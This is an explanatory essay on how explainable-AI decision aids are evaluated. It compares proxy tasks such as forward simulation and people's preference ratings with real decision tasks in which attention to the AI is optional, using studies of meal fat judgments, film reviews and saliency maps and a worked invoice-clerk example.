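# Proxy tasks, user preference and real decisions when attention to an AI is optional

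## What is tested when people use an AI to decide

An AI decision aid is a system that offers a recommendation, with or without reasons, to a person who makes the final decision. Such systems assist people in healthcare, education and business. They make mistakes, so a person working with one does better than the system alone only by catching some of those mistakes without rejecting too much good advice. Explainable AI, which develops ways to show people why a system gave its answer, is partly an attempt to help with this. Its researchers need to know which explanations and screen designs lead to better decisions. Watching people make real decisions is slow and expensive, so researchers often give them a simpler task or ask which version they like. Whether these substitutes identify the right design is disputed, largely because they make people pay attention to the AI, which people may not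 do in their ordinary work.

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department gets 24 invoices every morning and must decide whether to pay each one or hold it for a query. Software recommends "pay" or "hold" and gives brief reasons, for instance that the amount is twice what the supplier usually charges. The clerk can compare these reasons with the invoice, but can also finish the task by simply following the recommendations or by ignoring the software. This is optional attention, meaning that a person can finish the task without examining the AI's advice or reasons. If the software kept its advice behind a button, opening it would be consultation. Scrutiny is checking the advice or the reasons against the invoice before deciding, and a clerk can easily consult the advice without scrutinizing it.

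A researcher who wants to know whether an AI's reasons are any good can use a decision task or a proxy task. In a decision task, the clerk makes the actual decision and may use or ignore the AI. A proxy task stands in for that decision. In one kind, called forward simulation, the researcher hides the AI's recommendation and asks the clerk to predict it from the invoice and the AI's reasons. The usual score is the proportion of correct predictions, measured over 20 test trials in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), an experiment on how accurate explanations need to be. A less common proxy task is counterfactual simulation, which *Rules or Weights?* (2026) defines as changing an attribute of the case to get a different prediction from the AI. The clerk would have to work out what change to the invoice would turn "hold" into "pay".

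Forward simulation scores a clerk's response to an invoice *x* by whether it matches the software's answer, *f(x)*, while the decision task scores it by whether it matches the right answer, *y*. If the software is wrong on 6 of the 24 invoices, a clerk who predicts it perfectly scores 24 out of 24 on forward simulation, even though six of those responses would be bad decisions. A clerk who copies the software in the decision task scores 18 without having to understand anything.

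Researchers also collect subjective measures, which are people's own ratings of trust, preference, usability, helpfulness or mental demand, typically on a five- or seven-point scale. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, had participants rate how far they trusted the AI and whether it had helped them, and then choose between two versions of it. Such ratings are common even in studies that also measure behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured how well people used AI advice, and 20 of them also collected subjective measures. However, ratings measure people's attitudes to a system rather than whether they follow its advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*,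 point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, regardless of how they feel about it. The clerk may have a low opinion of the software and still follow it all morning because there are 24 invoices to process and a meeting at eleven.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides the standard classification of these tests, sorting evaluations of explanations by who takes part and what they do. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, or a shortened version of it, such as doctors performing diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it and the researcher need not pay for experts. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Instead, the researcher takes a formal property, such as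 how few features a model uses, as a sign that people would understand the model.

Application-grounded evaluation of the invoice software would have accounts clerks make decisions about invoices. Human-grounded evaluation would ask volunteers recruited online to predict the software's verdict, and functionally-grounded evaluation would count the lines in each explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give forward simulation as an example of human-grounded evaluation, along with counterfactual simulation and a test in which people choose the better of two explanations. Prediction tasks and simple preference tests were therefore originally in the same category, as affordable approximations of application-grounded evaluation.

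The term "proxy tasks" has two meanings. Doshi-Velez and Kim use it only for evaluation without people. Buçinca and colleagues, and much of the later literature, use it for tasks that people perform, such as forward simulation. This later sense is the one that matters for questions about attention. It is close to the human-grounded level, except that experts as well as lay people may take part.

The three levels also describe only how realistic the people and the task are, not whether the person has to look at the AI. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers looked for the exits of mazes with a simulated AI's help. The task is artificial, but the participants chose the exit themselves and, like the clerk, could use or ignore the AI's suggestion. A study can therefore be unrealistic in its people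 and subject matter and still make attention to the AI optional, as it is in real decisions. This matters because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied on lay people or crowd workers.

Most papers on explainable AI don't test their explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of a large database that found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, could be confirmed to have tested their explanations on people. The search relied on phrases in titles and abstracts, so it must have missed some, but even a tenfold undercount would put the figure at 7%, as the paper points out. Many of the 128 only asked people whether an explanation seemed explainable, or which of two seemed more so. Forward simulation is a fairly demanding test by comparison, and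 researchers who gave it up would probably ask questions like these or not test on people at all.

Doshi-Velez and Kim did not assume that results would carry over from one level to another, and listed as an open problem which factors a simplified task must preserve to keep the essence of the real one. Five years later, Liao, Zhang and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, still called the design of such tasks an open question in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022). Optional attention may be one of the factors that simplified tasks fail to preserve.

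### Counting the two ways of going wrong

A person deciding with an AI's advice can make two kinds of error, so counting correct decisions is not enough to judge a decision task. Overreliance is accepting the advice when it is wrong, measured as a share of the cases in which it is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting the advice when it is right, measured as a share of the cases in which it is right. In the clerk's morning, the advice was wrong in 6 cases and right in 18.

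| How the clerk works | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every recommendation | 6/6 = 100% | 0/18 = 0% | 18 of 24 |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 3/6 = 50% | 9/18 = 50% | 12 of 24 |
| Checks, with middling judgement | 3/6 = 50% | 3/18 = 17% | 18 of 24 |
| Checks, with good judgement | 1/6 = 17% | 1/18 = 6% | 22 of 24 |

The copying clerk and the clerk with middling judgement get the same number right. One never catches a mistake; the other catches half of them and pays for it by overruling three good recommendations. With only two possible answers the relation is exact. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *O* is overreliance and *U* is underreliance, then

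share of correct decisions = *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*).

Here *p* is 0.75, so a percentage point of underreliance costs three times as much as a percentage point of overreliance. Any feature that makes people more suspicious of the software has to be quite selective in the suspicion it produces, or the clerk ends up no better off. (With more than two possible answers the formula is too generous, since someone who rejects a wrong answer may pick another wrong one.)

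How often people follow the AI is, on its own, a poor measure of how well they decide. If the clerk follows the software on exactly 18 invoices, she makes 24 correct decisions if those are the 18 on which it is right, but only 12 if they include all 6 of its mistakes. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point about an AI that is right two-thirds of the time: people who follow it in two-thirds of cases can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100% correct. The range narrows as people follow more often, and someone who always follows gets exactly the AI's accuracy.

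Overreliance also needs careful interpretation, because some of it can be chance agreement with the AI. The coin-tosser in the table ignores the software but is still counted as accepting half of its wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore gave their mazes four exits, which lowered the rate expected from guessing to 25%.

Studies also use different denominators to calculate overreliance. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, ask people for a first answer and then count only the cases in which that answer differed from the AI's. Suppose the clerk, deciding alone, would have made the same mistake as the software on 2 of the 6 bad recommendations, and accepts the software's answer on 1 of the other 4. Their method gives an overreliance rate of 1/4, or 25%, while dividing by all the wrong recommendations gives 3/6, or 50%, for the same behaviour. The narrower count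 isolates the influence of the advice. The wider one needs no first answer, so it also works for tasks in which the advice is on the screen from the start. "Overreliance" and "underreliance" without qualification mean the wider count. On the narrower count, Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors accepted 26% of an AI's misdiagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, the doctors rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

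### The argument from optional attention

Buçinca and colleagues combined these points into an argument against relying on proxy tasks, and also reported experiments in which people judged the fat content of meals. Their argument has the following steps.

1. A person cannot do a proxy task without attending to the AI.
2. In a real decision, attention to the AI is optional and costs effort.
3. People often save effort.
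4. Designs differ in the effort they demand, so optional attention affects them unequally.
5. So the design that does best, or that people like best, on a proxy task may not be the one that yields the best decisions.

Premise 1 is nearly true by construction. The exception is a clerk who knows invoices well, who could ignore the reasons, work out the right answer and predict that the software will give it. Since the software is right on 18 of the 24, that strategy scores 75%, but it cannot predict the software's mistakes. The premise is most likely to hold when the person has no knowledge of the subject, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* used a task of that sort.

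Premise 2 describes only some working arrangements. Buçinca and colleagues write that people making actual decisions "can choose whether and how much to attend to the AI". An employer who made the clerk write down a reason for every payment would take away part of that choice, and the argument would apply less to that office. Premise 3 is a claim about psychology. As Vasconcelos and colleagues describe it, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain by it.

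The argument depends mostly on premise 4. If making attention optional reduced everyone's scrutiny by the same proportion whatever the design, proxy tasks would overstate how well each design performs but would still tend to rank the designs correctly. The ranking can change only because some designs lose more attention than others.

The invoice software could come in two versions. The long version prints a full page of reasons, and a clerk who reads it catches 5 of the software's 6 mistakes. The short version prints one line, and a clerk who reads it catches 3. This example assumes that clerks who don't read copy the software's advice, that reading never leads anyone to reject good advice, and that the page that exposes more mistakes also makes the software easier to predict. A test that requires everyone to read then favours the long version, which would yield 23 correct decisions against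 21 under that condition. But if reading is optional, clerks might read the full page for 3 invoices in 10 and the single line for 9 in 10. They would then catch an average of 1.5 mistakes with the long version and 2.7 with the short one, so the version with the better explanation would lead to fewer correct decisions, 19.5 against 20.7.

The order flips only when clerks read the short version much more often than the long one. The ratio between the two reading rates has to exceed the ratio between the mistakes caught, which here is five to three. If clerks read the long version for 6 invoices in 10, they would catch 3 mistakes with it, and it would keep a slight lead.

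The phrase "or that people like best" in the conclusion needs a little more support. People who have to work through every explanation may well give the tiring one a low rating because of effort they could have skipped at work. But researchers also collect ratings after decision tasks, where attention was optional, and premises 1 to 4 give no reason to distrust those ratings. Buçinca and colleagues treated the claim that preference fails to predict performance as a separate hypothesis, and it needs its own evidence.

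The conclusion is worded "may not", which is much weaker than "does not". All four premises are true both in the invoice example where the order flips and in the one where it holds. A single experiment in which the order reversed would establish the "may", and Buçinca and colleagues worded their hypotheses accordingly. But a developer could not decide from that experiment alone whether to give up proxy tasks. That decision depends on how often the two kinds of test disagree about which design is better, and on how many good decisions are lost when the wrong design is chosen. In the invented case, the wrong choice leads to 1.2 fewer good decisions per 24 invoices, but only experiments can measure the loss for real systems.

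## The experiments that compared a proxy task with a real decision

Buçinca and colleagues tested their argument in two online experiments that used the same 24 photographs of meals. Each photograph came with a yes-or-no question about whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the meal's nutrients. In the proxy study, people predicted how an AI would answer. In the decision study, a separate group answered the question themselves with the AI's help. In a third, much smaller study, people made the same decisions while thinking aloud. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could set how often it was wrong.

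The AI gave two kinds of explanation. Inductive explanations showed similar examples, here photographs of four other meals that the AI had classed with the one in question. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, so that a person could apply general rules, such as that bacon is fatty. Either kind could reveal a mistake. One list included avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets, and the examples shown with a plate of churros and chocolate let people see that the AI had mistaken it for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

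### Predicting the AI's answer

In the proxy study, people saw the photograph, the AI's reasons and the true fat content of the meal, then predicted the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 200 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They kept the 183 who passed common-sense questions such as what colour the sky is. Each person saw inductive explanations for 12 meals and deductive explanations for another 12. The AI was wrong about three meals in each set.

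People predicted 64% of the AI's answers correctly with either kind of explanation. Where the AI's reasons were mistaken, the figures were 40% with examples and 41% with ingredient lists. The scores therefore gave no ground for choosing between the designs, but the ratings did. If they had to judge the fat content of meals, 62% would rather have worked with the inductive AI, and 58% trusted it more. They also found it slightly less tiring, rating its mental demand at 2.79 on a five-point scale against 2.94 for the deductive AI, and 61% said that the deductive AI took more thinking. (The paper prints a p-value of .0006 for the difference in ratings. This looks like a misprint, since the accompanying test statistic, F = 7.75, gives about .006. The difference is statistically significant either way.)

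Showing the true fat content let everyone use the expert clerk's shortcut of predicting that the AI would be right each time, which again scores 75%. The proxy task therefore did not strictly force people to attend to the explanations.

People averaged only 64%, so most cannot have used the shortcut consistently. Their scores work out at about 72% on the meals the AI got right and 40% on the ones it got wrong, compared with 50% on both for random guessing. They would have scored higher by ignoring the explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* treats being able to predict the AI as a minimal requirement for explanations meant to improve decisions, but people could meet that requirement in the meals task without any explanation. The tie at 64% is therefore weak evidence that the two designs conveyed the AI's workings equally well.

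### Deciding with the AI's advice

The decision study showed the AI's recommendation instead of the true fat content. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 113 people, again through Mechanical Turk, and kept 102. Of these, 18 were randomly assigned to work without the AI, 19 to see its recommendations without explanations, and 65 to see recommendations with explanations. Those 65 saw inductive explanations in one half of the session and deductive explanations in the other.

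People without the AI answered 46% of the questions correctly, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Those who saw only the recommendations got 68% right, and those who also saw reasons got 74%. The gain from reasons was statistically significant (p = .02), but the test's degrees of freedom match the number of answers (2,016), not the number of people (84). One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the 6-point gain is probably less certain than the p-value implies, especially with only 19 people in the group that saw recommendations without reasons. The AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who copied every recommendation without looking at the plate would have beaten the average in all three groups.

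The two kinds of reasons led to similar accuracy overall. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with examples and 48% with ingredient lists. Since the questions had only two possible answers, overreliance was 37% with examples and 52% with lists. Underreliance was 22% with examples and 19% with lists, a difference small enough to be chance.

| | Inductive (examples) | Deductive (ingredient lists) |
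|---|---|---|
| **Proxy study, 183 people** | | |
| Correct predictions, all meals | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the AI's reasons were mistaken | 40% | 41% |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Decision study, 65 people who saw reasons** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

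Later discussion of the paper's performance results relies mostly on the 15-point gap on wrong advice, which is based on few observations. If the decision study distributed the AI's mistakes as the proxy study did, each person saw only three of them with each design. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 26 points, so examples probably helped people catch mistakes, but the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

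Of the 65 people who saw reasons, 63% preferred the deductive AI, 65% trusted it more and 68% found it more helpful, even though they caught fewer mistakes with it. This fairly directly supports the claim that preference can fail to predict performance, because the same people gave the ratings and made the decisions in the same task. Total accuracy did not differ significantly between the two designs, so the result doesn't show that people preferred the design that was worse overall.

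### How often the AI must be wrong for examples to win

The better design depends on how often the AI is wrong. People did slightly better with ingredient lists when the advice was right and considerably better with examples when it was wrong, so examples gain as mistakes become more common. If *e* is the AI's error rate and the four accuracies in the table stay fixed, then

correct decisions with examples = 0.78(1 − *e*) + 0.63*e*

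correct decisions with ingredient lists = 0.81(1 − *e*) + 0.48*e*

The two are equal when 0.03(1 − *e*) = 0.15*e*, which gives *e* = 0.03/0.18, or about 17%.

| AI's error rate | Examples | Ingredient lists | Copying every recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.3% | 79.4% | 95.0% |
| 16.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 83.3% |
| 25% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |

At the experiment's 25% error rate, examples lead by 1.5 percentage points, or about one meal in 67. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, ingredient lists would lead by 2.1 points. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the difference between 78% and 81% was not statistically significant. If the true difference is zero, examples lead at every error rate. If it is 6 points, the error rate at which the two tie rises to about 29%, and ingredient lists lead even at the experiment's 25%.

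The calculation also weights both kinds of error equally. If accepting a wrong recommendation did three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the error rate at which the two designs tie would fall to about 6%, and examples would be the better choice for all but very accurate systems. The accuracies are also unlikely to stay fixed in practice. People who found that an AI was wrong only once in 20 meals would probably start to follow it more. This would help them, because at that error rate copying the AI beats both designs by more than 15 points.

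Whether examples expose an AI's mistakes seems to depend on the subject. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) gave people decision tasks, with 659 identifying handwritten digits and 665 judging whether reviews were positive or negative. Inductive explanations made people more inclined to agree with the AI, even when it was wrong. On digits where the AI was confident but mistaken, people who saw similar examples did worse than people who saw no explanation. All the examples came from the class the AI had chosen, so a badly written 4 that the AI took for a 9 might appear beside three real 9s, and the mistake could look reasonable. A mistake is easier to question when fries appear next to churros, because the two foods look less alike.

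In *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, another 2023 paper by Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 184 people decided whether to buy or sell stocks with an AI's help. When the AI was confident, they made better decisions with deductive explanations than with inductive ones. Neither paper compared a proxy task with a decision task, so neither contradicts the argument from optional attention. But a designer who had read only the meals experiment might conclude, wrongly for digits, that examples protect people from an AI's mistakes.

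### Whether optional attention explains the difference

In the online proxy study, 62% of participants preferred the inductive AI, compared with 37% in the online decision study. With groups of this size, the 25-point gap is about three and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and found the same main results, though they give no figures. The repeats make chance an even less likely explanation, but they don't show what caused the reversal, because any peculiarity of the original set-up would have been there the second time too.

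The proxy study found no difference in performance between the designs. The decision study also found no difference in total accuracy, but it found a clear one when the AI's advice was wrong. The proxy scores therefore missed a difference, which is a less serious failure than favoring the wrong design.

In the decision study, people caught more mistakes with the inductive AI. A developer who had run only the proxy study and followed people's preferences would have chosen that AI, while one who had followed preferences in the decision study would have chosen the deductive AI. So at this error rate, the experiments contain no case in which a proxy task led to the worse design. They do show that a proxy task can fail to predict what people will like when they make decisions, and can fail to reveal a difference in how well they catch mistakes.

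Buçinca and colleagues explain the results by mental effort. People in the proxy study had to work through the explanations, so they favoured the less demanding kind. People in the decision study could skip the demanding ingredient lists and follow the recommendation, so they accepted more wrong advice with lists than with examples. They still preferred the lists, and the researchers suggest that an AI may seem more competent when its reasons take more thought.

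This account fits the premises that people save effort and that designs differ in the effort they demand. However, the researchers did not measure attention in either study, for instance by recording how long people looked at the reasons. They collected ratings of mental demand only in the proxy study, where the two designs differed by 0.15 on a five-point scale, a small difference to explain both a reversal of preference and a 15-point gap in accuracy. The two halves of the explanation are also in some tension, because people who skipped the lists to save effort would have had little chance to be impressed by how much thought the lists required, unless a glance was enough.

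The difference may also come from what people could see on the screen. People in the proxy study were given the true fat content and only had to guess the AI's judgment of the meal. Those in the decision study had to estimate the fat themselves, and their score without help suggests that they were bad at it. A list that names nuts and cream cheese gives them something to reason from, whereas four more photographs of food largely present the same difficulty. They may well have found the lists more helpful for this reason, however closely they read either kind of explanation. The question about preference also meant something different in the two studies, because people in the proxy study had to imagine a task that people in the decision study had just done.

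The participants may also have differed, since they were not randomly assigned to the two studies. The proxy study paid $2 for about seven minutes' work (roughly $17 an hour), while the decision study paid $5 for about ten minutes (roughly $30 an hour). This difference in pay might have attracted different workers or affected how much care they took.

Attention was not entirely optional in the decision study either. After every meal, people who had the AI's help rated how far they agreed that they understood how it had made its recommendation. Expecting that question 24 times gave them a reason to look at the explanation. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, review evidence that questions put to people during a task can change how they perform it. In one experiment, people who rated their confidence after each item of a reasoning test scored higher than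 people who gave no ratings, though other studies found no such effect. Those ratings concerned people's own answers rather than an AI's, so the evidence applies only loosely to the decision study. If the repeated question did draw attention to the explanation, it made the decision study more like the proxy study. Real work without such questions could then differ from a proxy task by more than these experiments suggest.

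Results on a proxy task can also differ from results on real decisions when people have to pay attention to the AI. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), people predicted a model's estimate of each apartment's price before giving their own. They did not follow the model's useful estimates more closely when using the version they predicted best. Something similar could have contributed to the results with meals.

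An experiment could separate attention from these other causes by keeping the decision task and the screen the same for everyone. Half the participants, chosen at random, would have to answer a question about the AI's reasons before deciding, while the other half could ignore the reasons. Each half would use both designs, and the software would record how long people spent on the reasons. If optional attention is the cause, the two designs should rank differently by accuracy in each half, and the design with the larger drop in reading time when the reasons are optional should also have the larger drop in accuracy.

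### People who thought aloud

The third study came closest to such a comparison, although Buçinca and colleagues had not planned it as one. They invited 11 people, mostly graduate students aged 23 to 29, to do the decision task in person, think aloud during each decision, and then answer interview questions. The researchers wanted to learn why people had liked one design but performed better with the other, so they expected the same preferences as in the online decision study.

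The results were closer to those of the proxy study. Eight of the 11 participants preferred the inductive AI, nine said they trusted it more, and ten found it easier to understand. Several said that the ingredient lists made them think harder and take longer. One person who preferred the examples took them as a sign that the AI had data behind it. Another reasoned that an AI that could recognise steak probably knew more than they did about the fat in it. That is a plausible reason for trusting a deductive explanation, and it is unrelated to skipping the explanation.

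Buçinca and colleagues suggest that speaking aloud forced people to pay attention to the AI. Someone who has to talk while deciding needs something to talk about, and the AI's reasons are on the screen. On this view, thinking aloud is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance, and it made a decision task with optional attention more like a proxy task. If so, researchers who use the method to watch people work with an AI will see them take more care than users would in practice.

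Eight out of 11 is limited evidence because the group is so small. If 37% of people really preferred the inductive AI, as in the online decision study, a group of 11 would contain eight or more of them only about 2% of the time, so something other than luck was probably involved. But these were young graduate students in a room with a researcher, while the online participants were paid workers at home. No comparable group did the task in silence. Any of these differences could have changed which AI people preferred.

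Research on thinking aloud gives the suggestion mixed support. Double and Birney describe a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which people who only voiced their thoughts performed no differently from those who worked silently, while people who also had to give further information, such as explanations of their thinking, performed better. In one exception, thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on a reasoning test, but not younger adults'. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, randomly assigned 99 people to think aloud or not while answering trick questions, such as what place a runner is in after passing the person in second. The obvious answer, first place, is wrong, so any extra reflection should improve scores. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on them.

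The effect of thinking aloud seems to depend on how researchers run it. Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen (2009), in *Scrutinising usability evaluation*, compared silent work on websites with a strict form of thinking aloud and with the relaxed form common in software tests. The strict form made tasks take longer but had little other effect. The relaxed form changed how people looked around and navigated, and raised their mental workload. The meals study asked people to verbalize their thought process while making each decision, which is compatible with either form. If the sessions were relaxed, or if people felt they had to justify their choices to the researcher, the suggestion that speaking increased their attention is reasonable. It also concerns preferences, which could shift even where test scores do not.

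The think-aloud participants' mistakes are harder to explain. Many said that examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when the AI gave examples than when it listed ingredients. The online decision study found the reverse. Sometimes they did not notice that the main photograph showed a different food from the other four, and sometimes they thought it was similar enough. Extra attention could explain this if ingredient lists reveal more mistakes to people who read them, but the lists gave no advantage in predicting the AI's mistakes in the proxy study, where people had the most reason to read them.

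## What predicting the AI's answer can and cannot show

The proxy study with meals had no group that predicted the AI's answers without explanations, so its score of 64% cannot show how much either kind of explanation helped. The study also rewarded anyone who assumed that the AI was right. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) presents prediction tests that avoid both problems. In these tests, 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics predicted the answers of one AI that judged whether film reviews were positive and another that judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

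### How a prediction test works

Their version of forward simulation has four steps.

1. The person studies 16 examples, each with the right answer and the AI's answer but no explanation.
2. The person predicts the AI's answers to 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back at the examples.
3. The person studies the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. The person predicts the AI's answers to the same new cases a second time.

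The score is the change between the two rounds:

gain = prediction accuracy with explanations − prediction accuracy without them.

The new cases come without explanations, because many explanations give the answer away. LIME, a common method that lists the words or facts that pushed the AI towards its answer, also displays the probability the AI assigned to that answer. The AI is wrong on half of the new cases, so someone who ignores it and works out the right answer every time scores 50% at predicting the AI's answer.

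In counterfactual simulation, a person sees a case, the right answer and the AI's answer, then predicts what the AI will answer when the researcher edits the case. The person does this in two rounds, and the second adds an explanation of the AI's answer to the original case. Hase and Bansal chose the edits so that half of them changed the AI's answer. They asked people to predict the effects of edits rather than invent their own edits because predictions are easier to collect in large numbers.

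In one test item, the AI had classed the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and the edited version read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The LIME explanation listed "funny" and "moment" as the main positive words and gave "sucks" a small negative weight. The edit kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with a similar word, so the AI's answer would probably stay positive, as it did. Three of six predictions were right without explanations and five of six with them, a gain of 33 percentage points.

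Someone who starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For the film review this is 0.33/0.50, or 67%.

Most explanations helped much less than that. Hase and Bansal tested five methods. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on the income data, and a method that showed a similar known case raised it by about 10 points in counterfactual simulation. No other gain was statistically significant, but the margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could have missed modest benefits.

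A prediction can be wrong for reasons other than a flawed explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI whose explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks. A person would predict that the AI will answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can use them. If the AI has wrongly classed pigs as non-omnivores, it will answer "no" without contradicting its explanation. The score therefore depends partly on how much background knowledge the person and the AI share.

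### Explanations that are partly wrong

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* used forward simulation to find out how accurate an explanation has to be. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and showed them curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve was random except for a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) that the researchers had added over 15% of its length. The random parts had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to see which one mattered, though the heatmap marked only its location and not the class.

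The researchers randomly assigned people to heatmaps that overlapped the right stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone did 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without it.

| Overlap with the right stretch | People | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy also varied widely between people. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% overlap or below, nobody exceeded 75%. Only 12 of the 23 successful predictors could say that the AI relied on peaks and valleys, so people can predict an AI fairly well without being able to state its rule.

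Everyone saw a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether the poor heatmaps were useless or misleading. The simulated AI was right about every curve, so predicting its answer was the same task as finding the right answer. The experiment therefore did not test whether people would notice an AI's mistakes.

### Whether prediction is a minimum requirement

The same paper acknowledges that success on a proxy task may not carry over to decisions, but defends the task as a minimum requirement. Explanations that cannot help people predict the AI in a controlled setting, where people have no knowledge of the subject to fall back on, are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. If this is right, developers could use forward simulation as a filter, discarding the designs that fail it and running costly decision studies only on the rest.

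However, people can make better decisions with an AI they can't predict if they can check its answers. Few people could predict which two factors of 8,051 a program will print, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. Similarly, if the accounts clerk reads that an invoice has the same number as one paid in March, she can look up the March payment and decide whether to hold the new invoice, even if she has no idea which invoices the software will flag tomorrow. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) cites a 2023 review of explainable AI by Fok and Weld, who suggest that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer.

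This objection is stronger against some prediction tests than others. If the researcher hid the software's recommendation but showed the clerk the reason about the March payment, she would easily guess "hold". A reason that lets someone check an answer often reveals the answer too. The clerk's reason would pass a test that shows reasons for each new case, as the heatmap experiment did, but could fail Hase and Bansal's forward simulation, which doesn't show them. Passing the easier test is a more plausible minimum requirement, but that test rules out fewer explanations, since an "explanation" that merely stated the AI's answer would pass it perfectly.

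Even the easier test could reject a useful design if the participants know nothing about the subject. A lay person might not be able to tell from a highlighted patch on an X-ray what the AI concluded, but a radiologist might notice a shadow there that she would have missed, and judge it for herself. Müller notes that in research on visual inspection, outside explainable AI, correctly highlighting the relevant area has consistently improved people's performance. Most people who make decisions at work know something about their subject, so a design's failure with people who don't is weak grounds for discarding it.

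Passing the test is not enough either. In a decision task the AI's recommendation is already on the screen, so the clerk gains nothing from being able to predict it. She needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she should overrule the AI only when, given everything she knows, it is more likely wrong than right. If she learns from its explanations that it holds every invoice above £5,000, she can predict its answer to any large invoice, but she has no reason to overrule it unless she also knows, say, that this supplier's large invoices are routine.

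### Looking at the AI or at the image

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affected an AI's answer. Müller reviewed 68 studies of how these maps affect human performance. The task focused on the AI in 37 of them, for instance by asking people to predict its answer or detect a bias, and on the image in 27, usually by asking people to classify it. The other four had tasks of both kinds.

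| | Tasks focused on the AI | Tasks focused on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Maps helped most with | finding faults and biases in the AI | learning to tell similar categories apart |
| Maps mostly failed to help with | understanding why the AI confuses similar classes | classifying everyday objects, similar species or medical images |
| Benefits usually appeared when the AI was | wrong | right |

The last row matters most for choosing between tests. In the image-focused studies, the benefits of maps mostly disappeared when the AI was wrong, and in some studies maps made people more likely to accept wrong answers. A developer who tested a map with an AI-focused task might still conclude that it helps people deal with the AI's mistakes.

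Optional attention could explain this pattern, but so could Müller's account, in which a saliency map, which shows where the AI looked, helps only if the task depends on knowing that. Müller describes three experiments in which people always had to predict the AI's answer. Maps helped when the AI relied on a bias or on a strategy that people could learn, but not when it confused classes that looked alike. People needed to attend to the AI equally in all three experiments, so attention cannot explain why the maps helped in only some of them.

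The review compares separate studies that differed in their images, participants and control groups, and only 53% of them reported a statistical analysis of performance. It also gives little support to forward simulation itself. In AI-focused tasks, maps helped mostly when people had to find biases, and no study in which people only had to predict the AI's answer found that maps helped consistently.

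### When understanding the AI is the job

Müller included AI-focused tasks partly because they are informative for developers and for people who evaluate the safety of vision systems. The developer of the invoice software already knows the right answers for her test invoices. She has to work out how the software will treat invoices that nobody has tried, not decide whether to pay them. An explanation showing that the software holds every invoice from a new supplier is valuable to her even if no clerk would ever read it. Predicting the AI is close to her real decision task, and copying its answers would not help her.

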